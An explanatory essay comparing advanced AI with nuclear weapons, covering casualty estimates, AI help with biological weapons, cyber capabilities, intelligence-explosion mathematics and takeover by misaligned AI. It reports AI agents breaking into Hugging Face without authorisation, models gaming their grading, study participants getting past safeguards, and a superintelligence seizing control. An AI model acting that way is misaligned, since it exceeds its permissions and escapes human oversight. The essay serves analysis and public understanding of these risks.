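# Comparing Advanced AI with Nuclear Weapons: Lethality, Volatility and Rival Projects

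## What is being compared, and who compares it

Since about 2023, scientists, company heads and governments have regularly compared advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with nuclear weapons. Some mean that AI could kill on the same scale. Others mean that it could escape its makers' control, that a country should build it the way the United States built the atomic bomb, or that the world should govern it with treaties and inspections. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others, so each has to be tested separately.

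### Terms

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus can split into two lighter ones, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. Those neutrons can split further nuclei, which release neutrons in turn, creating a chain reaction. Power station operators hold this reaction steady, but in a bomb it grows with every round of fission and ends in about a millionth of a second.

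The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime programme in which the US government, with British and Canadian help, built the first atomic bombs. Its scientists tested one in New Mexico in July 1945, and the United States dropped two more on Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August.

The other side of the comparison is AI models. A model's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called the model weights. Computers adjust the weights little by little during training, as the model processes huge amounts of text, code and other data, so nobody writes them by hand. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Compute means the chips and computing power that developers use to train and run AI.

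Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is far better than people at nearly all of them. Both terms describe what a system can do, without specifying how it is built. Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals other than those its makers or users intended. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, illustrated the pace of AI progress in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that four years earlier, models could hardly produce one sensible line of code, and now they wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies, including Anthropic.

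### Five claims in one comparison

"AI is like nuclear weapons" can mean any of the following:

1. *Lethality.* AI could kill as many people as nuclear weapons could.
2. *Volatility.* AI could run away, or act far outside what its makers predicted, somewhat as a chain reaction grows by itself once it has started.
3. *The race to build.* Work on advanced AI resembles the Manhattan Project or the Cold War arms race, with rivals hurrying because they fear coming second.
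4. *The balance of power.* Advanced AI would change what states can do to one another as much as the bomb did after 1945.
5. *Control.* The methods that have limited nuclear weapons, such as treaties, inspections and restrictions on key materials, would also work on AI.

Any of these can be true while another is false. A warhead in its silo is lethal but does nothing unless there is an order or an accident. AI agents (programs that take actions on their own) can be volatile without killing anyone, as when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face without authorisation in July 2026, an episode that RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026) recalls.

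AI could also be as lethal as nuclear weapons without changing the balance of power. If a model helped a small group make a dangerous virus, the death toll could match that of a nuclear attack and still leave the United States, China and Russia roughly where they stood towards one another. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) discusses whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues against the balance-of-power claim in particular, on the grounds that a state either has a nuclear weapon or has none, and even a crude one changes its position in the world, whereas the strategic value of AI rises by degrees. That argument, if correct, has no bearing on the lethality claim.

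Countries can also race for something that isn't deadly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they raced to the Moon largely for prestige. The control claim can be false even if the other claims are true, since people can copy model weights but not uranium.

### Who draws the comparison, and what for

The best-known version of the comparison is a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit. It called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside other "societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear ...". The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders had not signed.

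The sentence makes a rather weak comparison. It places one risk among others that deserve attention, and somebody could sign it without any view on how AI would kill people or what would prevent it. The headline of the press release was stronger, putting the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers' stated aim was simply to "open up discussion", because people found the most severe risks hard to raise.

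Others used the comparison to suggest institutions for governing AI. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), UN secretary-general António Guterres proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested something like the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. IAEA inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material into weapons, while the US commission regulates power stations, where the main worry is an accident.

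Officials in Washington, meanwhile, were citing the bomb as a success. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, quotes that line and also quotes the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, who in February 2025 called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". (Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence* (2025) quotes him as saying "new Manhattan Project" in March.) Neither phrase contains a warning about AI. The commission and Wright were making the race claim and the claim about the balance of power that underlies it: the prize is so large that the country must get there first.

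In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accepted much of that but rejected the conclusion. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They find it useful to compare AI to electricity or the printing press, but think such comparisons hide the danger to national security. They prefer to compare it to nuclear, chemical and biological technologies together, because each adds to a nation's power and could also cause mass destruction. Companies are already funding several "AI Manhattan Projects", they write. But a government rush to build superintelligence, in their words quoted by Semafor, "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide". They expect rivals to sabotage such a project instead, and their theory of deterrence, mutual assured AI malfunction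 (MAIM), rests on that expectation.

An article in Common Dreams draws an even more hostile lesson from the same history. The builders of the bomb justified their work by the need to beat Nazi Germany, but that threat had largely subsided before they finished. The writer concludes that outpacing rivals will not make anyone safe. Different parts of the 1940s history can therefore be used to argue for or against racing.

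By 2026 the comparison was common. In March, Chakravorti (2026) argued in *Foreign Policy* that AI should be considered alongside nuclear weapons rather than electrification. Amodei has warned that powerful models may soon have less in common with aircraft or cars than with "weaponizable nuclear materials", a phrase that Barron's' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Compares AI Risks to Nuclear Weapons, Proposes Safeguards* highlighted. This comparison is more careful than one with bombs, because nuclear materials have peaceful uses and someone has to take a further step before they kill anyone. In his June essay, Amodei asked the US government to require tests for risks in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the essay would revive two accusations against Anthropic, that it seeks strict rules to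 lock in its own dominance and that it uses frightening scenarios as marketing.

Those accusations matter, but they cannot settle whether Amodei is right about the risk, and people outside the big companies speak in much the same terms. Bengio, a professor in Montreal, told AFP in mid-September 2026 that AI is "an international challenge, a bit like nuclear weapons are an international challenge", and called for institutions and treaties. Bengio has a different kind of stake, since LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded to develop safer AI, received CAN$300 million from Canada and Germany the next day, according to RTL Today. That same week Ivonne A-Baki, a candidate to succeed Guterres at the UN, called for AI to be regulated as nuclear weapons are, in an AFP interview published in Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). Guterres warned at the same time against a race that weakens safety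 standards.

In September, President Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as "hoaxes". In October, announcing a federal task force on AI, he described the technology as bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the internet, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Those comparisons suggest growth and a lead worth having, rather than arms control.

Gibbons is critical of the nuclear comparison but accepts one part of it that none of the five claims covers. A US president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide, nearly alone, to release a model whose misuse might eventually harm millions. The harm from the model is less direct, since it comes through whoever misuses it, but in both cases much depends on one person's judgement.

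### How an argument by analogy can fail

An argument by analogy starts from two things that share some features. One is known to have a further feature, and the arguer infers that the other has it too. The inference is only as strong as the link between the shared features and the further one.

Uranium and AI chips are both physical, expensive, hard to make and available from few suppliers. States have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons partly by controlling uranium, so perhaps they can slow the spread of dangerous AI by controlling chips. This argument is weaker to the extent that properties other than scarcity made uranium controllable. Uranium is easier to detect than chips because it is radioactive. A thief who steals a finished model's weights can also make as many copies as storage allows, whereas a thief who steals a bomb has only one bomb.

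Another mistake is to treat an argument for one claim as proof of a different one. A speaker might persuade an audience that AI could be as deadly as nuclear weapons, then wrongly assume that this also shows that an IAEA for AI would work, or that the country must win the AI race.

A writer can also compare AI to the wrong nuclear event. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, objects to comparing AI to a sudden all-out nuclear attack. It proposes nuclear winter as a better comparison, a disruption that spreads through global systems in complicated and uncertain ways. This directs attention to disinformation and eroding trust rather than to a single catastrophic day.

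### What scholars use it for

Some defenders of the comparison reply that it can be useful even where AI and nuclear weapons are not much alike. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, gives the fullest version of this reply in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). Hatz searched two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then checked their reference lists for more. Hatz included works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear domain. Hatz then excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging properly with a nuclear case or theory, works that made no recommendations, and works on extending existing agreements to particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons, which left 43.

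The analyses fall into four problem areas. One group studies the early years of a transformative technology, especially the period between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first test in 1945, when scientists knew that a bomb was possible in theory and argued over whether to keep quiet about it. A second group studies international security. It borrows from deterrence theory but mostly declines to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, since AI has uses across the entire economy. The third group looks for international institutions and agreements. The IAEA is a favourite model here, though most analyses stress its limits. The fourth and newest group studies domestic safety regulation. These authors draw on the rules for nuclear power, under which an operator must show in advance that risks stay below a set threshold, and on the special liability law for nuclear accidents. Hatz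 finds them quite optimistic. This may be partly because they compare AI with reactors, which regulators have decades of practice in keeping safe, and hardly ever with bombs.

Across the four areas, Hatz identifies three ways the analogy can be useful even if AI does not closely resemble nuclear weapons. First, it gives people a vocabulary for discussing deterrence or stability and for saying precisely where AI differs from the nuclear case. Second, it offers cautionary lessons. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement US dominance. A plan for AI that locks in one country's lead could be rejected for the same reason. Third, the analogy widens the range of policies that people are willing to discuss, because serious statesmen once considered handing the most dangerous technology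 of their day to an international body.

This is a good answer to critics who think a list of differences settles the matter, but it is incomplete. The Baruch lesson still requires a political similarity, because it applies only if today's governments distrust a rival's monopoly as Moscow did. Borrowed vocabulary also comes with assumptions. Anyone who speaks of deterrence assumes that each side can see roughly what the other is doing and can threaten something the other values, and both are open questions for AI projects. Hatz writes that the three uses "benefit from some minimal commonality" between the two domains, but "depend on" would be more accurate for the Baruch lesson and for deterrence.

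The selection also limits the finding. Hatz included only works whose authors had already decided to draw lessons from the nuclear record, so the review can show how those authors use the comparison, but not whether they would have learned more from aviation or the history of biotechnology.

All of these comparisons draw on a single case, because nuclear weapons have been invented only once. Several of the scholars in the review acknowledge that history offers no second run in which the Baruch Plan succeeded or the physicists kept their secret, and that the surviving record may be biased. Hatz adds a difficulty on the AI side. Earlier studies drew mostly on the 1940s, while more recent ones draw on the treaties and regulators of later decades, so the period of nuclear history that best fits AI may be changing faster than researchers can write about it.

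## How many people each could kill, and by what route

The United States has used two atomic bombs in war, and nobody knows exactly how many people they killed. *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?* (Wellerstein, 2020) reports that published figures cluster around two totals. The lower total, about 110,000, comes from US government and military estimates in the 1940s. The higher, about 210,000, comes from Japanese and other scientists who redid the count in the 1970s and included Korean forced labourers, commuters and others the first estimates had missed. Both totals depend on how many people were in the two cities on the day, for which there is no record, and Wellerstein sees no good reason to average them.

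The world now has far more warheads than it had in 1945. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that there were about 12,187 in January 2026, with about 9,745 available for use. About 4,012 of those were deployed with missiles and aircraft, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. The total is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads. The number available for use rose by about 130 in a year.

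### Blast, then famine

A warhead kills by heat, blast and radiation, and most of its direct victims die within moments or over the next few months. A false alarm might prompt the order to launch it.

In a large nuclear war, most of the deaths might come later and far from the targets. Burning cities could send soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would normally wash it out. The soot would stay there for years, blocking sunlight and ruining harvests, an effect known as nuclear winter. In the best-known estimate, from 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues calculated that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion (reported in *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review).

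Xia and colleagues ran a climate model with six quantities of soot, from 5 to 150 million tonnes. They used the resulting temperatures, rainfall and sunlight to simulate crops and fish stocks, then worked out how many people each country could still feed. In their largest war, 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT) kill 360 million people directly, and more than 5 billion have no food by the end of the second year. In the smallest war, 100 warheads of 15 kilotons each, roughly the size of the Hiroshima bomb, kill 27 million directly and leave about 255 million without food. The figure of 2 billion for India and Pakistan assumes a much bigger war, with at least 250 weapons, each more than six times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

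The famine figures also depend on how people would behave. Xia and colleagues assume that countries stop trading food and have used up their stores after the first year, and they leave out greenhouses, hardier crops and unconventional foods such as seaweed. These choices raise the estimated toll. Xia and colleagues also lower the estimate by assuming that each country shares out its food to keep as many people alive as possible, which few governments would manage after a nuclear war.

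The main scientific dispute is about the soot. Jon Reisner and colleagues predict that the fires would produce less of it and spread it less widely, with milder results. According to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at the US nuclear weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. Ross suspects that institutional interests play a part, because a strategy built on striking first makes little sense if the smoke from a successful first strike would starve the attacker too. That may explain the laboratories' scepticism, but they could still be right about the soot.

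Observations don't settle the matter either. Smoke from recent forest fires in Canada and Australia rose into the stratosphere, as the famine models require, but it contained at most a 250th of the soot in Xia's smallest war. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress requested, finds that uncertainty accumulates at every step from detonation to famine. It also considers a country more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it, and its scenario for a large war has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as Xia's. But the review excludes radioactive fallout, a major limitation that Susan Solomon, one of its authors, discusses in an interview with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

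It is reasonably certain that a large nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, and it could kill billions if the severe soot estimates are right. *Extinction of the human species* describes such a war as unlikely to wipe out humanity directly. An AI catastrophe would have to kill hundreds of millions of people to be comparable.

### Help with biological weapons

Researchers have tested biology more than any other route by which AI could kill large numbers of people. A disease that spreads from person to person can kill far more people than its maker could reach directly. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions.

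For a chatbot's answer to lead to deaths on that scale, somebody must want to cause them, make a workable plan, get the materials, succeed in the laboratory and release the result. Then doctors and governments must fail to contain it. AI can most obviously help with the planning, which is largely reading and reasoning. Many people have been reassured by the difficulty of the laboratory work, which requires tacit knowledge, the know-how that people get from doing experiments rather than reading about them.

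Two studies from February 2026 tested the planning and the laboratory work separately. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices hard biology problems to solve on a computer, some with a limit of 13 hours. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Participants with AI were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet, and at least 2.6 times as accurate at the bottom of the margin of error. They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. Nearly 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The study had only 57 participants, and they knew whether they had AI, which could have affected how hard they tried.

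*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result from a real laboratory, where 153 novices worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone, without training in the equipment, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the leading models of the time, with certain safety filters switched off, while the rest had just the internet. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 finished the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

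The trial doesn't rule out that AI can help an amateur make a virus. With only four successes in one group and five in the other, it could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The AI group also got further through most of the steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range from 0.74 (AI makes success less likely) to 2.62.

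The models have also improved since. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice, for example about which pieces of DNA to use. Models from 2026 were more accurate. The participants' inexperience was therefore only part of the problem, and bad advice from the models is becoming a smaller part. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. Some biologists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, think people were wrong to rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier in the first place. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest path to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.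 Repeating the trial with late-2026 models would provide better evidence than any of these arguments.

Novices may also be the wrong people to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with some university biology could gain more, since they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five real cases that point the same way, in which Anthropic blocked scientists' worrying biology conversations with its Claude models. Someone who already knows how to run experiments might want help only with the one part of a project that they can't do.

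All of this evidence measures how much AI helps users rather than how many people could die. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews what the tests measure and how far that is from an estimate of real-world risk. Converting a fourfold gain in accuracy into a number of deaths would require knowing how many capable groups want to start an epidemic and how well the world would contain it, neither of which a laboratory trial can measure.

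### Attacks on infrastructure

An attacker who wanted to kill through computers would first have to find a software flaw and write code to exploit it. The attacker would then have to reach the machines that run a power grid or a water supply, and damage them so badly that engineers couldn't restore service before people began to die of cold, thirst or lack of medical care. Causing that much damage is by far the hardest step, because operators can switch to manual control, replace equipment and bring in supplies from elsewhere. No known cyberattack has killed people in large numbers.

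The best evidence on AI concerns the first two steps. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but couldn't determine how much the model helped people find flaws in practice. Defenders can use the same ability to repair software before anyone attacks it, so the danger depends a lot on who gets the model first and how quickly defenders install the repairs.

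Even people who take the threat of AI cyberattacks very seriously tend to rank it below nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a state's critical infrastructure, and they class it as "subnuclear". That seems right for an attack on a single country's power grid. A simultaneous failure of electricity, fuel and food distribution across several countries could be much worse, but the evidence on Mythos Preview is about software flaws and doesn't show that anyone could cause or sustain such a failure.

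AI could also kill on a nuclear scale without any new weapon, by helping to start a nuclear war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, worry that states under pressure will hand launch decisions to machines, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. They also warn that an adversary might manipulate the AI, or that officials might trust it too much in a crisis. Kristensen and Korda write that AI already contributes to many nuclear command systems, but analysts assume that it mainly does supporting work, such as predicting maintenance needs and running training simulators. Secrecy makes that assumption hard to check. The death toll would be that of a nuclear war, a figure on which Xia and Reisner disagree.

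### Takeover by misaligned AI

The third route could kill people without any human wanting them to die. Developers would build a misaligned superintelligence and fail to notice or correct the problem. The AI would then gain enough control over money, computers, people or weapons that nobody could stop it. It would use that control in a way that killed people, either because they were in its way or because it had no use for the things that keep them alive.

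Rendall and colleagues treat this as the one danger of an AI race that earlier arms races did not have. They write that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs or field mice, and that it might also outnumber humans, since AIs can copy themselves. Many who share this worry think AI could reach that level quickly by improving itself, though there are arguments on both sides.

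For today's systems, the hardest step is gaining and keeping power in the physical world. Agents can already act together in ways their makers did not authorise, as in the Hugging Face break-in, but they are still very far from controlling factories and armies. A superintelligence might find that step easy, because it could persuade or pay people to do what it couldn't do itself. Much of the disagreement is about whether it would be easy, and nobody can run a trial to find out.

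An AI takeover might kill everyone, or it might leave everyone alive but without any say over their future. That range of possible death tolls is wider than for any of the other routes, and its upper end is higher than for nuclear war.

### What the percentages mean

Nobody can observe a takeover in advance, so researchers have asked experts how likely one is. The largest such survey, from 2023, is also the one Rendall and colleagues cite for its forecasts of when AI will overtake people. Katja Grace and colleagues invited researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part, about 15% of those contacted. Worry about AI may have made people more or less likely to reply.

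One group of respondents gave a median probability of 5% that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. Another group answered almost the same question, except that it specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and their median was 10%. If both groups had the same beliefs, the second median should not be higher, because losing control is only one way AI advances could lead to that outcome. The more specific question probably drew higher answers because it brought a vivid story to mind. Both questions also combined extinction with disempowerment, so neither median is an estimate of the chance that everybody dies.

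The survey's forecasts of timing were even more sensitive to wording. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks.

Some experts are much more worried than the median expert. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Forbes Australia's report of the lecture, he worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. His warning deserves weight because he knows this kind of training as well as anyone, but it is one person's judgement.

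Engineers can measure a bomb's yield, the energy it releases, in a test that others can repeat. Nobody can measure the probability of an AI takeover this way, because one has never happened and experts don't agree on a theory from which to calculate it. Estimates can still be useful. The likelihood of nuclear war is also a judgement, and governments base a great deal of spending on it.

Nuclear casualty models estimate how many people would die if a given war took place, while the AI surveys collect estimates of how likely a terrible outcome is. A 5% chance of an AI catastrophe can't be ranked against 5 billion deaths in a war without estimates of how many people the catastrophe would kill and how likely the war is.

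### Slow harm, and doubts about mass death

Some critics think it is a mistake to picture an AI catastrophe as sudden. Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack, who proposed the nuclear winter comparison in the 2024 essay from CISAC and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warn that equating AI with a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous moments of the arms race. They think AI is already doing slower damage, for example through social media algorithms that increase polarisation.

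The essay is right that harm can spread through a system without one deadly moment, but nuclear winter is an odd choice for a less apocalyptic comparison. In Xia's largest war scenario, famine threatens about fourteen times as many people as the explosions kill. Nuclear winter also begins with a decision to launch, whereas distrust builds up from millions of small acts, many of them harmless on their own. This slower harm leaves more time to respond, but it could still make a sudden disaster worse, for example if people no longer believed health officials during an epidemic.

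Other sceptics doubt that AI's cleverness would translate so directly into physical effects. Rendall and colleagues report an argument from the political scientist James Fearon and the defence analyst Paul Scharre that even brilliant ideas must get through procurement and production before they change anything. Fearon and Scharre are discussing economic growth, but the same steps would slow an AI-designed weapon. Their objection is strong against scenarios that need new factories or fleets of robots, but much weaker against a virus, which copies itself as it spreads, or software, which anyone can copy at almost no cost.

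AI has never killed people on anything like this scale, which should make people cautious about precise forecasts. But the same was true of the atomic bomb in 1944, when physicists had good reason to expect it to work. The evidence for the biological route is much weaker than their calculations were, but it is the best evidence for any of the AI routes, and it has become more worrying during 2026.

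| Threat | Possible scale | Route to the deaths | Delay | Human decision needed | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions | 110,000–210,000 in 1945; hundreds of millions in a large war | Heat, blast, radiation | Moments to months | Launch order, barring an accident | Good after one bomb; doubtful after a large war |
| Nuclear winter | Up to about 5 billion; disputed | Soot, failed harvests, famine | Months to years | The same launch order | Climate recovers over a decade or more; extinction unlikely |
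| Pathogen made with AI's help | Tens of millions or more; no reliable estimate | Laboratory work, release, epidemic | Weeks to years | Somebody must make and release it | Fair, if containment and medicine work |
| AI-aided attack on infrastructure | No precedent for mass death | Long loss of power, water or medical care | Days to months | Usually an attacker's | Good, if engineers can restore service |
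| Takeover by misaligned AI | From nobody to everybody | AI gains power and people cannot correct it | Unknown | Building and deploying it; no intent to kill | Possibly none |
| Slow social damage | Unclear | Distrust, polarisation, weaker institutions | Years | Many small ones | Good, if people act in time |

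## Chain reactions and AI that improves AI

People who fear that AI could escape its makers' control often picture a nuclear chain reaction. Each fission causes more fissions, and each AI system might help build a better one, which would then build an even better one. Physicists can describe the nuclear process with a short equation and test it. Economists and philosophers have a similar equation for AI, but they are much less sure what numbers to put in it.

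### From Szilard's idea to the first reactor

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed harnessing atomic power as "moonshine". As Hendrycks and colleagues recount, the physicist Leo Szilard read the remark the next day and sketched the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. He didn't know of an element that could sustain one. Chemists in Berlin discovered the fission of uranium five years later.

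Even in uranium, many neutrons never cause a fission. Some escape through the surface, and other nuclei absorb some without splitting. The multiplication factor, k, takes account of these losses: it is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. When k is below 1 the reaction dies out, and when k is above 1 it grows. At exactly 1 it holds steady, and physicists call the reactor "critical". The number of neutrons, N, changes according to

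dN/dt = (k − 1)N/l

where l is the average lifetime of a neutron. This is exponential growth, with a doubling time of 0.69 × l/(k − 1). A reaction with k only slightly above 1 can still grow very fast if l is short.

On 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago started the first reactor, Chicago Pile-1. It was a stack of graphite blocks and uranium, with cadmium rods that absorbed neutrons to hold the reaction back. The team pulled out the last rod until k was about 1.0006. A neutron in such a pile lives for about a thousandth of a second, so the formula gives a doubling time of about 1.2 seconds. At that rate the reaction would have grown more than ten-million-fold in half a minute.

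In fact each doubling took more than a minute, because about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 come late. The fragments of the split nucleus release them as they decay, on average about 13 seconds after the fission. These few delayed neutrons raise the average lifetime from a thousandth of a second to about 0.085 seconds, and the formula then gives a doubling time of about 100 seconds. (A fuller calculation, which treats the different fragments separately, gives a little under 80.)

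The delayed neutrons could slow the reaction only because k was so close to 1. Without them, k would have been about 0.994 and the reaction would have died out, so it could grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrived. If Fermi's team had raised k above about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons, which fission releases at once, could have kept the reaction growing by themselves. The doubling time would then have dropped towards a second or less, too fast for a person to control with a rod. Instead, the team watched the reaction grow for some minutes and shut it down at about half a watt.

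Bomb designers want k as high and l as short as possible. In a lump of nearly pure uranium-235, a neutron lasts for about ten billionths of a second. If k is about 2, the number of neutrons doubles with every round of fission, and 80 doublings take about 0.8 millionths of a second. By then a single neutron has led to the fission of about a kilogram of uranium, more than fissioned in the Hiroshima bomb. About 99.9% of the energy comes from the last ten doublings. The delayed neutrons don't matter, because they take millions of times longer to appear than the whole reaction lasts. The reaction ends when the heat blows the metal apart and so many neutrons escape that k falls below 1.

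### The same loop with AI

The mathematician I. J. Good described the AI version in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design better machines, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out how later writers turned this into mathematics. They began with an equation that economists use for the growth of technology:

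dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ measures the returns to research effort. It is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

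With a fixed number of researchers and a positive β, progress in percentage terms slows down. But suppose AI does the research, and let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work it gets out of a given amount of compute. The labour force is then compute multiplied by A, so it grows whenever the software improves. If compute stays fixed, the equation becomes

dA/dt = c × A^(1 − β + λ)

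where c is a constant. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, because the extra research labour more than makes up for the increasing difficulty. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| λ | β | Each doubling, compared with the last | First ten doublings | Eleventh doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | About 7% shorter | 3.7 years | 3 months |
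| 0.5 | 0.5 | The same | 5 years | 6 months |
| 0.35 | 0.5 | About 11% longer | 8.3 years | 17 months |

With λ at 0.6, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many of them would take a total of about fifteen times as long as the first, or seven and a half years. A would then be infinite. No real quantity of this kind becomes infinite, so the equation must stop applying before then.

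The table also shows two differences between AI and a nuclear reaction. As long as k stays the same, the number of neutrons doubles at a constant rate, even in a bomb. In the equation, AI with λ above β would double faster and faster. Falling short of the threshold is also less reassuring for AI, because a nuclear reaction with k below 1 dies out, whereas AI software with λ below β keeps improving. Even in the slowest case in the table, it becomes about a thousand times more efficient in just over eight years.

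### How short the loop can get

Ord thinks the equation leaves out an important factor, the time it takes to go once around the loop. He calls this the generation time, a term from the study of epidemics, populations and nuclear chain reactions. A company has to design, train and test a model before that model can help with the next one. If each round takes some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. So A can't become infinite by then, however large the gains per round.

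Growth could still be extraordinarily fast. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued, growth would accelerate forever, but the measure would never reach infinity. He expects AI progress to be less extreme. It would speed up while AI shortens the generation time, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and then level off. The hardware, the training data or the kind of neural network in use might cause it to level off long before AI reached any ultimate limit of intelligence.

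The loops that improve AI vary in length. An AI agent can rewrite the software that surrounds a model in seconds, while better training methods take months and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. Ord expects the quickest loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes. If he is right, they resemble the prompt neutrons in Fermi's pile, which couldn't keep the reaction going by themselves. The speed of progress would then depend on the slower work of training new models, and developers would have weeks or months to examine each model before it built the next. But AI might also shorten training, and nobody has measured how close the quick loops are to sustaining growth without new training.

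A fast loop could be dangerous even if growth never came near infinity. Ord worries that it would speed up AI capabilities more than safety research or public deliberation, and that one misaligned AI could corrupt all its successors. A fast loop could also give a project that was slightly ahead a decisive advantage over its rivals.

### What the estimates of returns are worth

Growth accelerates if the ratio of λ to β is greater than 1. Davidson (2026) calls this ratio r in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* Researchers commonly estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research resources.

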